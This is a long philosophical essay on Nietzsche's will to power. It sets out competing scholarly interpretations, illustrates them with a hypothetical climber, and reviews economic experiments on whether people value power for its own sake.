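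Nietzsche wrote the notes published as *The Will to Power*, so they are good evidence of what he was thinking about, but they are weaker evidence of what he was prepared to defend. Some scholars have argued that he rejected the whole project, because in 1888 he asked his landlord in Sils Maria to burn some papers that were later included in the book. Jing Huang replies that only 11 of its sections come from those papers, and that they mention the feeling of power just once. Nietzsche gave up a title and a plan in 1888, but he was still writing about the will to power in *The Antichrist* that autumn.

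### The case against the strong doctrine

Nietzsche's doctrine might be about human motives, about all living things, or about everything that exists. In section 23 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he describes psychology as the study of the forms and development of the will to power. His claims about discharging strength and about exploitation concern all life. Section 36 and some of the notes extend the idea to rocks and stars. The two broader versions amount to the strong doctrine that everything living things do, or everything that happens, is will to power.

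In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, Brian Leiter argues against the view that Nietzsche took every action to be will to power. In section 6 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche says that "where the will to power is lacking there is decline", and that mankind's highest values lack this will. If every action were will to power, it could not be lacking anywhere. Leiter finds the same assumption, that not everything is will to power, in other late passages. Nietzsche writes in *Twilight of the Idols* that liberal institutions undermine the will to power, and in *Ecce Homo* he lists it beside affects and desires among the terrible aspects of reality.

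A defender of the strong doctrine can answer that "lacking" means "weak", as when someone who is short of money says he has none. This reading fits section 17 of *The Antichrist*, where Nietzsche speaks of the will to power declining, but it fits section 6 less well. But if the will to power is always present to some degree, it will be hard to detect in people who show no sign of it.

Leiter also argues that if the will to power were Nietzsche's fundamental principle, it would be strange for him to say almost nothing about it in *Ecce Homo*, where he reviews his life and all his earlier books, or in the new prefaces he wrote for four of those books in 1886. The prefaces are weaker evidence than *Ecce Homo*, because the four books they introduce all came out before he had used the phrase in print, while *Ecce Homo* also covers *Zarathustra*, *Beyond Good and Evil* and the *Genealogy*.

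The most famous statement of the doctrine is section 1067, which the editors placed at the end of *The Will to Power*. "This world is the will to power — and nothing besides!" Nietzsche wrote, adding that his readers were this will too. Montinari showed that Nietzsche had discarded the note by the spring of 1887. Leiter thinks this conclusively discredits the passage. It does discredit treating the passage as Nietzsche's last word, but he could have discarded the draft and kept the idea. Later in 1887 he published the *Genealogy*, which says that a will to power operates in all events, though most of the examples around that line are organs and customs.

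According to Montinari, section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil* is what survives of the discarded note in the published books. Nietzsche's argument there is hypothetical. If our desires and passions are the only reality we know directly, we should try to explain everything with one kind of causality before assuming several. If we also believe that the will causes things, we should try treating it as the only cause, in matter as well as in minds. If all our drives and organic functions, including nutrition and reproduction, then turned out to be forms of will to power, we would have the right to call every active force will to power.

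Maudemarie Clark, whose argument Leiter reports, points out that Nietzsche rejects one of these suppositions, that the will has causal power. He writes in *Twilight of the Idols* that the will "no longer moves anything", and he denies its causal power elsewhere. He therefore couldn't use the argument to establish its conclusion for himself, because he thought one of its premises false. In section 34 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, two sections before the argument, Nietzsche also asks whether the world that concerns us might be a fiction, so a reader would hardly expect a straightforward theory of the universe to follow.

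Clark thinks Nietzsche is being ironic when he describes the world as will to power. In section 9 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he mocks the Stoics for claiming to find in nature a morality they had put there themselves. Clark concludes that he knowingly does the same with power, so his picture of the world expresses his values. In section 22, he imagines someone who reads nature as a struggle of powers where physicists read laws. He expects the objection that this too is only interpretation, and answers "so much the better".

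### The defenders of a wider doctrine

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) read Nietzsche as the last metaphysician and took "will to power" to be Nietzsche's name for what every being essentially is. He thought Nietzsche's real philosophy was in the unpublished notes. Readers who agree with him will not be troubled by what *Ecce Homo* leaves out, but they have to rely most on the notes, which are the material that Montinari's findings cast the most doubt on.

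Richard Schacht also takes the doctrine to be about the fundamental character of life and the world. Anderson places him among the scholars who treat it as something like a scientific conjecture. Read this way, it is a more ordinary kind of claim, which can be false. Some physicists of the time described matter as centres of force rather than solid particles, and Nietzsche praises an early version of that theory in section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil*. But describing matter as force doesn't show that forces aim at anything.

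Loeb (2021), in *The Role of Values in Nietzsche's Metaphilosophy*, attacks Clark's reading of the opening of *Beyond Good and Evil*. He argues that Nietzsche is criticising earlier philosophers for attributing to the whole world what is true only of human beings, a small and untypical part of it, and is not encouraging later philosophers to do the same. On Loeb's account, Nietzsche's own method is to subtract these human additions, and the will to power is what he finds when he has done so. Loeb explains the comparison between our drives and the world as a thought experiment that helps us grasp a truth Nietzsche has reached in another way. On this reading, the comparison shows that we resemble the world and doesn't project human traits onto it.

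The text gives some support to both Clark and Loeb. In section 6 Nietzsche says what every great philosophy "up till now" has been, and Loeb reasonably takes this to leave room for a different kind in future. But in section 9 Nietzsche says that a philosophy which begins to believe in itself always creates the world in its own image and "cannot do otherwise", which fits Clark's reading better. If Loeb is right, Nietzsche sincerely believed the cosmic doctrine, but his sincerity doesn't make it more likely to be true, and willing looks like the sort of human feature that the method ought to subtract.

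Miyasaki offers a different defence in *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology* (an ontology is a theory of what exists). He argues that Nietzsche reaches the doctrine by removing assumptions. The senses show change, and nobody observes an unchanging thing underneath it, so a thing is no more than its activities and relations. If so, there is no doer separate from the deed. There are also no separate causes, because each event belongs to a process that has no natural divisions, and no power exists without being exercised. Finally, events have no goals. Only activity that meets resistance remains, and Miyasaki thinks this is what Nietzsche means by will to power.

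This reading avoids Clark's objection because it doesn't need the will to cause anything. But it makes will to power a feature of every event, which is hard to reconcile with section 6 of *The Antichrist*, where Nietzsche says the will to power is sometimes lacking. Miyasaki also says that will to power, on this reading, is not a theory of desires, intentions or drives. If he is right, it doesn't compete with Hobbes's view, because activity could meet resistance everywhere even if people wanted power only to stay safe.

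The evidence that Nietzsche held the doctrine of will to power gets weaker as the doctrine's scope gets wider. He clearly meant it as psychology. He also applied it to living things in general in several of his published books, though in *The Antichrist* he allows that life can lose this will. The evidence that he applied it to the whole world consists of a conditional argument with a premise he rejected, a remark about "all events" in a discussion mostly about organisms, and some notes. Leiter thinks Nietzsche could not have believed that will to power explains all human behaviour, and that he is exaggerating or being ironic where he seems to say so. A strong tendency that can weaken and that competes with other motives would explain most of his examples. It is also easier to test, because someone can find a person who doesn't have it.

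### From what life seeks to what is good

In some of his notes, Nietzsche draws a conclusion about value from a claim about life. In one, quoted in an earlier version of Leiter's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004), he says that if life itself is will to power, nothing in life has value except the degree of power. Schacht accepts this inference because he thinks there is no alternative to the struggle for power, so it sets the standard for everything in life. Leiter replies that all living things also obey the laws of physics, but nobody concludes that obeying them is what makes a life good.

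He compares the argument with John Stuart Mill's 1861 argument for pleasure. Mill said that the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and that in the same way the only proof that something is desirable is that people desire it. But "visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" here means that they ought to desire it, and people desire many things that they ought not to.

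Leiter then tries to repair the argument. Many philosophers think that something can be valuable for a person only if that person can care about it. Suppose they are right, and that people can care only about power. Then if anything is valuable for them, it must be power.

The repaired argument is valid, but it needs a version of the strong doctrine on which people are unable to care about anything except power for its own sake. It isn't enough that they in fact seek only power. If even one person can care about music or her children for their own sake, the conclusion fails for her. Leiter adds that Nietzsche argues this way only in the notebooks. In section 2 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche does call power good, but as a definition, without deriving it from a theory of life.

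*Beyond Good and Evil* itself contains an objection to the argument. In section 9, Nietzsche asks the Stoics how they could do anything other than live "according to nature" if that means living according to life, and why they would make a principle out of what they already are and must be. One could ask Nietzsche the same question. If living things can't help seeking power, telling them to seek it is pointless, and if they can help it, he needs some other reason why they should.

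## What kind of power is willed, and can it be the most basic aim?

If power is the capacity to achieve one's aims, anyone who wants power seems to need some other aim already. A collector may want stamps for their own sake, but stamps would not exist if nobody had ever wanted to post a letter. Likewise, people could want power as an end, but it might still not be their only basic aim. If a woman had no aim except power, her power would be her capacity to get power, and that description doesn't specify what she would be trying to get.

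Maudemarie Clark raises this difficulty against readers who trace every motive to power. In the same chapter, *The will to power* (1991), she denies that Nietzsche believed the world to be will to power. She concludes that the will to power is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's other desires. People want food, company and knowledge, and they also want to be effective in getting whatever they want. Krch's *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence* (2014) quotes her phrase for power, "a sense of one's effectiveness in the world".

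A patient whose nurse feeds him all the soup he wants may still insist on feeding himself, even though he spills half of it. He doesn't want the ability to feed himself merely as a means to soup, since the nurse was a better means. Clark can therefore agree that people want power for its own sake. She denies only that hunger, curiosity and love all come from that desire.

A synopsis at Blackwell's describes a similar reading by Raymond Belliotti, in which the will to power is a second-order desire to have, pursue and attain first-order desires. On this reading, a person wants to have desires as well as satisfy them, so she might welcome a new taste for chess because it gives her something to pursue. On Clark's reading, she wants to be able to satisfy whatever desires she happens to have.

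Treating power as a range of options might avoid the difficulty, but it does not fit the people Nietzsche describes. A teenager may learn Spanish, welding and how to drive before he wants to go anywhere or build anything, just because he might want to later. This suggests that a capacity must be a capacity for something, but its owner need not want that thing yet. However, someone who wanted only options would learn to drive and then go only to places where he could learn more. Nietzsche's warriors, ascetics and philosophers all pursue other aims, so his interpreters have looked for a kind of power that a person can seek while pursuing something else.

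### A climber on the north face

A hypothetical climber, Ines, wants to stand on top of a mountain. A footpath up the south side takes four hours, and 99% of people who try it reach the top. The north face takes two days, and half of those who try it have to turn back. The routes are equally safe, the view is the same, and she will never tell anyone which one she took. She chooses the north face.

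If she wanted only to reach the top, she would be lowering her chance of getting there by 49 percentage points for no reason. The courier who cared only about delivering her parcel would have taken the path.

On Clark's reading, Ines also wants to be a person who can get up mountains. Climbing the north face improves that ability and shows her that she has it, while taking the path does neither. Her desire for effectiveness would make no sense if she didn't want to get up mountains or do anything else, but it can outweigh her wish to reach this summit today. The desire should weaken as she becomes sure of herself. Once she knows she can climb the face and has no more to learn from it, she has little reason to climb it again.

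### One drive with many outlets

Walter Kaufmann, whose 1950 book did much to restore Nietzsche's reputation among English-speaking readers, interpreted the will to power as the one basic human drive. He thought Nietzsche had discovered it by observing people, and he explained its many forms by sublimation, the redirection of a crude impulse into a more refined activity. For example, a barbarian who wants to torture his enemy may learn to want to beat him in a race instead, and his descendants may compete at writing tragedies. Kaufmann thought the highest form was power over oneself.

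On this reading, Ines may have bullied her brother at six and run races at twelve out of the same drive that now leads her to climb a mountain. She prefers the north face because she has to master her fear to climb it.

Kaufmann's answer to Clark's difficulty is that the will to power doesn't presuppose other wants, because those wants are themselves forms of it. But self-mastery requires something to master, such as Ines's fear. If her fear is a separate motive, the will to power is not her only basic motive. If her fear is also a form of the will to power, the same drive is on both sides of the struggle. Kaufmann accepted the second consequence and described the will to power as a single force that works against itself.

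Cassidy (2011), in *Will to Power*, objects that Kaufmann's interpretation ends in a tautology. It does if it fits anything a person might do, as Nietzsche's explanation of the fasting hermit threatened to. Kaufmann could make his claim informative by predicting what happens when a person loses one outlet for the drive. If Ines injured her knee and could never climb again, a single drive should appear elsewhere, perhaps in a harsh diet or a feud with the parish council. If she took up watercolours and was content to be bad at them, that would be evidence against Kaufmann's claim.

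In *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology*, Miyasaki raises a different objection to both Kaufmann and Clark. They treat the will to power as a motive, and he thinks a motive is something a person may or may not act on. That requires a neutral self to choose among motives, and Nietzsche denied that there was one. But motives can compete without a chooser. Thirst stops when a person has drunk enough, and a stronger motive can displace a weaker one, without any further self intervening. Nietzsche often describes such contests, so he could have thought that the will to power was one motive among several.

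### Are drives small agents?

Other interpreters place the will to power inside each of a person's drives. In section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche says that every drive wants to be master of the others and tries to philosophise in that spirit. Taken literally, this means that a person contains many small agents, which philosophers call homunculi. Katsafanas attributes this reading to Peter Poellner, who says that Nietzsche ultimately treats drives as agents. Clark and David Dudrick defend it at length in their 2012 book on *Beyond Good and Evil*, where they describe drives that command one another and recognise one another's authority.

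Appealing to homunculi would not remove Clark's difficulty, because a small agent inside Ines that wanted only to rule the other small agents would still need some other aim to use that rule for.

Drives conceived as small agents also explain very little. In a review of Clark and Dudrick's 2012 book, Katsafanas (2013) points out that Nietzsche uses drives to explain how people think and act, and that we learn nothing if the explanation is that people contain smaller things that think and act. Clark and Dudrick reply that the activities of drives are simpler than those of a whole person. Katsafanas doubts this, because to obey a command, an agent has to notice it, understand it, be moved by it and carry it out, which is most of what a person does.

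Clark and Dudrick also compare drives to wolves and chimpanzees, which have ranks without thinking of themselves as a political order. They infer that drives could have ranks without being conscious. Katsafanas answers that a chimpanzee giving way to a stronger one may have no thoughts about politics, but it is aware of the other's menacing posture. Ants live in ordered societies, but nobody supposes that they recognise authority. If drives were as simple as ants, they could form an order, but not the kind that Clark and Dudrick want, in which a drive ranks above others because they acknowledge its right to win.

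The usual alternative is that drives are dispositions. Christopher Janaway, for example, calls a drive a relatively stable tendency to activate some kind of behaviour. This avoids treating drives as little people inside us, but it leaves out too much. Katsafanas mentions a man who is firmly disposed to scratch his head when thinking, or to forget his keys every morning. Drives are supposed to interpret the world, and it would be odd to say that his tendency to forget his keys does this.

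John Richardson tries to fill the gap with natural selection. On his account, a drive is a disposition that selection produced because of a certain result, and the drive's values are the results it tends towards. Katsafanas objects that selection has strongly disposed an ascetic towards sex, yet the ascetic does not value it. He instead ties valuing to feeling, as when the aggressive man's drive made anger at a distracted cashier seem fitting to him. Saying that Ines's drive to climb wants to rule her then means that she thinks about climbing whenever she looks at a free weekend, a small inheritance or a colleague's strong forearms. The drive is the pattern in what she wants and has no wants of its own.

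### Power as growth

Richardson thinks each drive tends to enlarge its own activity. Katsafanas (2021), in *Review of John Richardson, Nietzsche's Values*, quotes Richardson's definition of power as "growth in control". Doyle (2021), in *Nietzsche on Power and Value*, describes how drives channel the will to power into separate efforts to grow in eating, sex, parenting or social standing.

This deals with Clark's difficulty. Power is always power in some activity, and each drive has its own activity, so nobody has to want power in general. The other aims also do not compete with power, since power consists in growing in them.

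For Richardson, a drive's growth also involves putting something alien to use. A drive grows when a rival's abilities start to serve it, not when it merely crushes the rival. Ines's fear used to keep her off mountains, but on the north face it makes her check her knots. Her fussiness, which annoys people at the office, goes into planning the ropes. Richardson would expect her to prefer the face because it brings so many of her traits into climbing. A long snow slope that was equally tiring but called on nothing new should not attract her in the same way.

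Katsafanas agrees that bending other wills to one's purposes is one way to grow in power, but doubts that it is the only way. A person may struggle for years to write a novel, paint a portrait or climb a mountain, and finally become able to do it. That looks like growth in power, but a mountain has no will to bend. Richardson might answer that the opposing wills are the climber's own impulses to rest and go home. This answer works less well for a painter who finally learns to paint hands. She has mainly acquired a skill, and it seems forced to say that she has won over an opposing drive.

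It also isn't clear that all drives tend to grow. Most people who eat well this year don't want to eat more next year. If natural selection shaped the drives, as Richardson holds, it should often have favoured drives that stop growing, because an animal whose appetite kept increasing would neglect its young and become too fat to run. Selection would produce drives that grow without limit only where further growth kept leading to more offspring. That may be true of the drive for social rank, but it clearly isn't true of thirst.

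Doyle thinks Richardson relies too heavily on selection. On her reading, drives are wills to power by nature, and Nietzsche extends the same idea to causes that never evolved. This reading avoids the objection about thirst but makes the doctrine much more ambitious than Richardson's version, which covers only living things. Richardson also explains the value of power by the value of life. He treats power as the level of life that Nietzsche values most, so on his reading even the value of power depends on something more basic.

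### Power as overcoming resistance

In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), Bernard Reginster proposed that the will to power is a will to overcome resistance. Power in this sense is an activity, and a person has more of it the greater the obstacle she overcomes.

Reginster accepts that the will to power depends on other desires. A rock face offers resistance only to someone who is trying to climb it, so Ines must want to reach the top to have any resistance to overcome. But she also wants to overcome resistance for its own sake, which explains why she climbs the rock face instead of taking the path. Similarly, chess players try to win, but they would be disappointed if every opponent resigned on the first move.

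A will of this kind cannot stay satisfied. When Ines reaches the top, the resistance is gone, and so is the activity she wanted. She has to find a harder mountain, because the same climb will offer less resistance next time. She would keep climbing even if nobody could take her last climb away from her, whereas Hobbes's people keep seeking power because what they have is never secure.

Reginster takes most of his evidence from the notebooks. In one note, now section 704 of *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche argues against the view that people act only for pleasure. He says that all movement and growth involve striving against resistance, and that this is unpleasant, so something other than pleasure must drive living things. Even the trees in a jungle, he says, fight one another for power. In another note, usually numbered 656, he says that the will to power can show itself only against resistance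 and therefore seeks it.

Krch points out that the argument against pleasure fails. Epicurus, who thought pleasure was the highest good, had already explained that people accept pains that lead to greater pleasures. Even if every action meets resistance, it doesn't follow that overcoming resistance is the goal. A man who pushes through a crowd to catch a train overcomes resistance, but he would prefer not to meet any.

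Reginster replies that Nietzsche contrasts power with happiness in the note, and that Schopenhauer defined happiness as getting what one wants. He concludes that power must be the activity of getting what one wants, not the state of having got it. Krch rejects this argument for two reasons. First, someone who wants to overcome resistance and succeeds has also got what she wanted, so she is happy by Schopenhauer's definition too. Second, Nietzsche did not share that definition. He wrote that pleasure accompanies the attainment of a goal but is not what moves people towards it, so he could separate power from pleasure even if power were the goal itself.

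Krch nevertheless thinks Reginster's definition is right, and defends it mostly from Nietzsche's published books. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche claims that living things seek to discharge their strength. Krch takes this to mean the same thing as Reginster's definition, because Nietzsche also says that a force can spend itself only on what resists it. But Krch describes the will to power as a tendency that each of a person's drives has independently, whereas Reginster considers it a desire.

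Miyasaki sees a contradiction in wanting to overcome resistance. If Ines wants to have overcome the north face, its difficulty is only a means, and she has no reason to seek more difficulty. If she wants the difficulty itself, she should not want to overcome it, since that would end it. Miyasaki concludes that Reginster has in effect attributed two basic desires to her, one for resistance and one for its removal.

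The desires don't contradict each other if they concern different times. Someone looking forward to dinner wants food on her plate at seven and none at eight, but she doesn't have two basic desires about food. Ines wants a process that begins with an obstacle and ends without one. She may be sorry when it ends, as a reader may be sorry to finish a good book, without having wanted it to go on forever.

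### Is power an activity or a capacity?

In 2012 the *Journal of Nietzsche Studies* published criticisms of Reginster's book by Clark, Nadeem Hussain and Ivan Soll, along with his response. According to Krch, Soll objects that "power" ordinarily means a capacity, which is why a strong man is still strong while he sleeps. It would be surprising if Nietzsche had used the word for an activity without saying so.

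Krch concedes that the usage is unusual but thinks Nietzsche's account of the self gave him a reason for it. Krch calls this account Heraclitean, after the Greek philosopher who taught that everything is in flux. If there is no doer apart from the deed, there is no strong man apart from his acts of strength, and no capacity apart from its use.

Doyle reads other passages the opposite way. In section 360 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche compares the cause of an action to a dammed-up quantity of energy, like gunpowder, and its apparent purpose to a match. Gunpowder has the ability to explode even if nobody ever lights it. Doyle adds that the "higher" people who wait for their moment in *Beyond Good and Evil* are powerful even while they wait. She concludes that drives are themselves power, and do not merely achieve it.

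Nietzsche seems to have held both views at different times, and interpreters have to decide which to give up. The choice affects how directly he disagrees with Hobbes. A king with a large army and no enemies has great power in Hobbes's sense but very little in Reginster's, because nothing resists him. If Reginster is right, Nietzsche and Hobbes partly mean different things by "power".

Hussain's objections mostly concern value. Reginster starts from the premise of Leiter's repaired argument, that people must be able to care about whatever is valuable for them. He adds that people do desire power, and concludes that power is good. Hussain (2012), in *Metaethics and Nihilism in Reginster's The Affirmation of Life*, replies that this confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one, since the premise doesn't imply that whatever a person desires is good. In his joking example, if he covets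 his neighbour's wife, his desire helps make him a bad person, but so does the commandment against coveting, which does not come from his desires. So even if overcoming resistance were everyone's deepest desire, a further argument would be needed to show that it was worth doing.

In the symposium, Clark questioned whether Reginster's account of affirming life fits the will to power as she understands it. She thinks that will is essential to producing everything Nietzsche values. This is a large role for a second-order desire, but a desire for effectiveness can shape a whole culture without being the source of other desires, such as hunger.

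### How much resistance, and does it have to increase?

Richardson agrees with Reginster that power involves overcoming resistance, but thinks this is not enough. Someone who climbed the beginners' wall at the gym every evening for years would always be overcoming some resistance, but she would not be growing.

Reginster can say that someone who overcomes only small obstacles has a little power. Ian Dunkle's proposal, which Katsafanas quotes, is more exact. A person expresses will to power in an activity if she overcomes more resistance by doing it than by not doing it, or if the resistance she overcomes in it increases over time.

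Suppose we could score resistance from 0 to 10. A veteran climber who overcomes 8 every weekend expresses will to power, although he has not improved in years, because he would overcome only 3 at home. A beginner who has gone from 1 to 2 to 3 also expresses it, because she overcomes more than she did before. This holds even if she is a surgeon who would have overcome 7 by working an extra shift. If the veteran gives up mountains for the beginners' wall and stays at 2, he meets neither condition, because he overcomes less than he would at home and is not improving.

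The scores assume that a rock face can be compared with an operation, and nobody knows how to do that. But the proposal does distinguish doing something hard from getting better at it, which Nietzsche conflates. Katsafanas lists several ways in which the two could be connected. Power might require growth. Growth might only be what usually happens to people who keep overcoming things, as runners find that they can run further. Or people might be able to will power without growing, but do so in a defective way. The texts leave all of these possibilities open, and Katsafanas thinks Richardson is too quick to equate power with growth.

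### Does every action aim at resistance?

Katsafanas applies Reginster's idea to everything people do. He argues that every episode of willing aims at power, and that a person wills power when she aims to encounter and overcome resistance while pursuing some end. Philosophers call such an aim constitutive, meaning that every episode of willing has it and that having it is part of what makes the episode one of willing.

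Katsafanas argues from the empirical claim that drives motivate all human action and a definition of a drive as a disposition to keep engaging in some activity. He thinks this amounts to a disposition to will power, and the distinction between a drive's aim and its object helps to explain why. The aim of Ines's drive is climbing, and the mountain is only the object that lets her climb. If she wanted the summit, she would want the climb to be over, but she wants to climb, so she needs a mountain that takes some climbing.

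Clark's difficulty does not undermine this view, because each action has its own end and power is a background aim that comes with it. Ines would be willing power on the footpath too, though less fully, because there is less to overcome there.

The weak step in the argument is the one from continuing an activity to seeking resistance. A man who hums while he washes the dishes is disposed to go on humming, and he needs no obstacle to do so. The man's breath and vocal cords do offer some resistance, as Katsafanas could reply, but he meets that resistance without aiming at it.

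*Normativity and the will to power* (Huddleston, 2016) asks whether Katsafanas's view is tenable, leaving aside whether Nietzsche held it. It begins with whether actions have a constitutive aim in the way Katsafanas supposes. Paying an electricity bill is an awkward case for this view. A woman who pays online wants the page to load and the payment to go through. If her action also aimed at resistance, a website that crashed twice before accepting her payment would have given her something she wanted. Katsafanas might plausibly reply that she wants to finish quickly so that she can get back to the piano, where she does want difficulty, but that makes resistance an aim of her playing and not of everything she does.

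Katsafanas doesn't claim that all possible agents would aim at power. He compares this aim to the way people see in three dimensions. A creature might perceive only two dimensions, and likewise there might be agents who were not moved by drives and did not will power, but such agents would be very unlike us.

Katsafanas wants the stronger claim about human action because he doesn't think that finding one's deepest motive is, by itself, a reason to act on it. Suppose a man realises that what he took for love of Francesca has always been jealousy and possessiveness. He would have good reason to change, and no reason to become more jealous. The same would be true of a will to power if he could get rid of it, but Katsafanas argues that he can't, because he will be seeking power whatever he does. The only open question is then whether his other values support that aim or work against it. An ascetic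 priest's ruling drive, for example, gradually undermines the priest's capacity to will power.

This is a better answer than Nietzsche gave to his own objection to the Stoics, that it is pointless to tell people to do what they can't help doing. On Katsafanas's view, people can't help willing power, but they can do it well or badly. Katsafanas still has to assume that people have some reason to avoid inner conflict. Someone who found the conflict interesting, or thought that being kind required it, might disagree.

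If all activity meets resistance, as Miyasaki holds, nobody has to aim at it. An article in the New Statesman (2007) similarly warns against picturing the will as a subject that wants an object it lacks, called "power". Miyasaki's view avoids both Clark's difficulty and the trouble over the electricity bill, but it no longer explains Ines's choice, since walking up the footpath also meets resistance. Miyasaki accepts this because he thinks Nietzsche used the doctrine to clear away bad explanations, not to supply new ones.

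### Getting more or wanting less

Reginster's later book, *The Will to Nothingness* (2021), is about *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for the lasting grudge that powerless people bear against those above them. In *Replies to Wallace, Queloz, and Kirwin* (2023), Reginster describes this attitude as an expression of the will to power. He also holds that modern morality restores the masses' sense of power.

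In *Ressentiment and power*, Wallace (2023) argues that ressentiment is essentially directed at other people. It arises when a social structure leaves some people deprived, and it includes hostility towards those who do better. If he is right, describing these people as frustrated in their efforts is not enough. If Ines failed to climb the north face, she would be disappointed, but she would have nobody to resent unless someone else had taken the equipment she needed.

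A morality can restore a person's sense of power without helping her get anything she wanted before. It could persuade her that what she couldn't get was never worth having. If power is the capacity to achieve one's aims, she might even have become more powerful, because a person can close the gap between what she wants and what she can get either by becoming more capable or by changing what she wants. A climber who fails on every hard route could take up gentle walks, sincerely lose interest in summits, and be fully effective for the rest of her life.

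Clark could reply that the desire for effectiveness is a desire to be able to satisfy any want one might come to have, so the walker does not become more effective by giving up mountains. The case is clearer on Reginster's definition, because she overcomes less than she used to and so has less power, however capable she feels.

### Three offers to the climber

So far, every reading except Miyasaki's can explain why Ines chose the north face. Telling those readings apart would require offering her another option.

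If a doctor offered a climber a pill that would make every mountain as easy for her as a footpath, on Clark's reading she would have good reason to take it, since it would give her the ability she wanted. Reginster would expect her to refuse, because nothing would be left to overcome. Kaufmann would also expect her to refuse, but because the pill would remove her fear without her having mastered it.

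Suppose a friend tells the climber about another rock face that is exactly as hard as the last one and needs the same skills. If overcoming resistance is enough for her, she should be pleased. If she wants growth in control, she should ask whether there is anything harder. On Clark's reading, she would not much mind missing the climb.

Ines could also carry 20 kilograms of stones up the north face, which would add a great deal of resistance. Most climbers would think this silly, although many admire people who climb the highest mountains without bottled oxygen, which also makes the climb harder. Reginster could say that resistance counts only when it stands between a person and a goal she cares about, and that carrying stones is no part of what Ines wants to do. But the stones do make it harder to reach the top. She seems to want the kind of difficulty that belongs to climbing as she understands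 it. This fits Richardson's and Katsafanas's accounts better than Reginster's, because they start from the activity.

Offers like these also complicate one of the signs that people want power only as a means, which is that they knowingly accept less of it in exchange for something else. A strong chess player who gives a weaker opponent a knight makes himself less able to win. On Hobbes's definition, he gives up power for the sake of a better game. On Reginster's, he gives up a capacity in order to have more to overcome, so he does it for power. An experimenter would have to decide which kind of power she was testing for before she could count the handicap as evidence.

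## Do people want power for its own sake?

People who hold power usually get other things along with it, such as money, safety and admirers, so watching them seldom reveals whether they wanted the power itself. Russell thought a politician's choice of policies revealed his motive. Some men enter politics to pass particular laws, whereas a man who wants power as an end chooses whatever goal he is likely to achieve. But a politician who changes his programme before every election may only want the salary. Questionnaires have the same problem, since someone who says she likes being in charge may be thinking of what it gets her. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) point out in *Who wants Power?* that survey answers usually express both a desire for power itself and a desire for what it brings.

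An experimenter can test whether people want power for its own sake by removing its other benefits. She offers people a power that can't raise their earnings, charges for it and records who pays. Suzie's father created a similar test when he gave her the concert tickets, because Frank could then see whether she still wanted his company.

### Keeping the right to decide

The economists Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening studied pairs in which one person had authority and could delegate it to the other. They report in *The Lure of Authority* (2012) that people often kept the authority even when giving it up was in their material interest. Those in charge also worked harder than was worthwhile, and many of those under them did too little. In a lecture on the same experiment, Fehr (2010) said that a substantial minority of the people without authority made no effort, although it would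 have earned them money.

These people may not have wanted authority for its own sake. Some could have misjudged the odds, and others may have dreaded handing over a decision and then seeing it go wrong. Fehr also found that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, predicted who held on to authority. A loss-averse person might refuse to give up authority she already had but never pay to acquire it.

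Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value making a decision themselves by comparing each person's choices with her own later choices. In the first part, a "principal" could either choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both decisions to an "agent". More effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to give up control. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

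In the second part, the experimenters offered her the same two prospects as plain lotteries, with no decision to make, and found the guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each. Suppose, using invented figures, that her own effort would give her a 60 percent chance of a prize, and that she would hand over the decision only if the agent's effort raised the chance to at least 70 percent. If she cared only about the money, she should value the two lotteries equally. But suppose she would accept $55 in place of the first and $66 in place of the second. She treated a $55 prospect with the decision in her hands as equal to a $66 prospect without it, so the decision itself was worth $11 to her, or 20 percent of the $55. Her attitude to risk affects both sums, so it doesn't explain the gap. In the actual experiment, the large majority of participants put a positive value on the decision, and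 the average gap was about 17 percent.

Three motives could produce this result. The principal may like choosing for herself, she may dislike being subject to the agent's choice, or she may like having power over what the agent gets. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a wish to affect someone else's earnings from a dislike of being affected by someone else's decision.

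### Paying to set a stranger's earnings

In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2017) used the Power Game to try to isolate the liking for power itself. Player A can let both players take $12.30, or she can pay a price that varies by round, up to $2, to set player B's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. B makes no decisions, so A isn't paying to escape B's control, and paying only lowers A's own earnings.

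Someone might still pay because she cares how much B gets, and the second part of the game tests for this. Suppose Anna pays 50 cents and sets Ben's earnings at $9, which leaves her with $11.80. In the second part, the experimenters have her choose between that same outcome and $12.30 each, with both options fixed. If she wanted Ben to have $9, she should choose the same outcome again. If she paid in order to be the one deciding, she should now take the $12.30, since she can no longer buy the right to set Ben's earnings.

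In the 2019 version of the paper, about 28 percent of participants paid in the first part and took the money in the second. They gave up more than 10 percent of what they could have earned to set B's earnings. About another 8 percent liked power and also cared about the outcome, while about 47 percent maximised their own earnings.

Participants who cared about the outcome were nearly all generous, and 94 percent of them always gave B the maximum. Those who cared only about power chose amounts across almost the whole range, some above $12.30 and some below, and they abandoned both the higher and the lower choices in the second part. This fits Nietzsche's remark in *The Gay Science* that we help and hurt others to exercise power over them. If these people had only been able to reduce B's earnings, they might have seemed spiteful. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that a taste for power could explain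 why people in some earlier experiments paid to destroy other people's money.

To test whether these participants had paid just because picking a number was more entertaining than doing nothing, the researchers ran a version in which the recipient was a charity. The range of choices was the same, but hardly anyone showed a taste for power. The taste also nearly disappeared when paying meant that a computer drew B's earnings at random. So the people who paid in the main game seem to have wanted the recipient to be a person, and their own choice to determine what that person got. In a third version, A could give B at most $12.30, which ruled out generosity. About as many people paid for power as before, but they would pay less for it.

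### Choosing between two equally good options

Gomez-Martinez and Herz observe that A always has some influence over B in the Power Game, so the game measures a taste for more power. They wanted to know whether people value having any power over others at all, so in June 2023 they recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico.

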